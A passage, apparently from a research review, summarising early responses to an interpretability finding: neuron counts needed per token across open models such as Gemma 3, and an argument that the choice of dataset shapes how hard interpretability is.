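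Most early respondents question how far the findings extend. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining a prediction neuron by neuron therefore involves more neurons in a larger model. This result does not affect the modularity estimate, and inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

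testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the choice of prompts. A main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, and a neuron with one job in ordinary text might have another in text that no one has tried.
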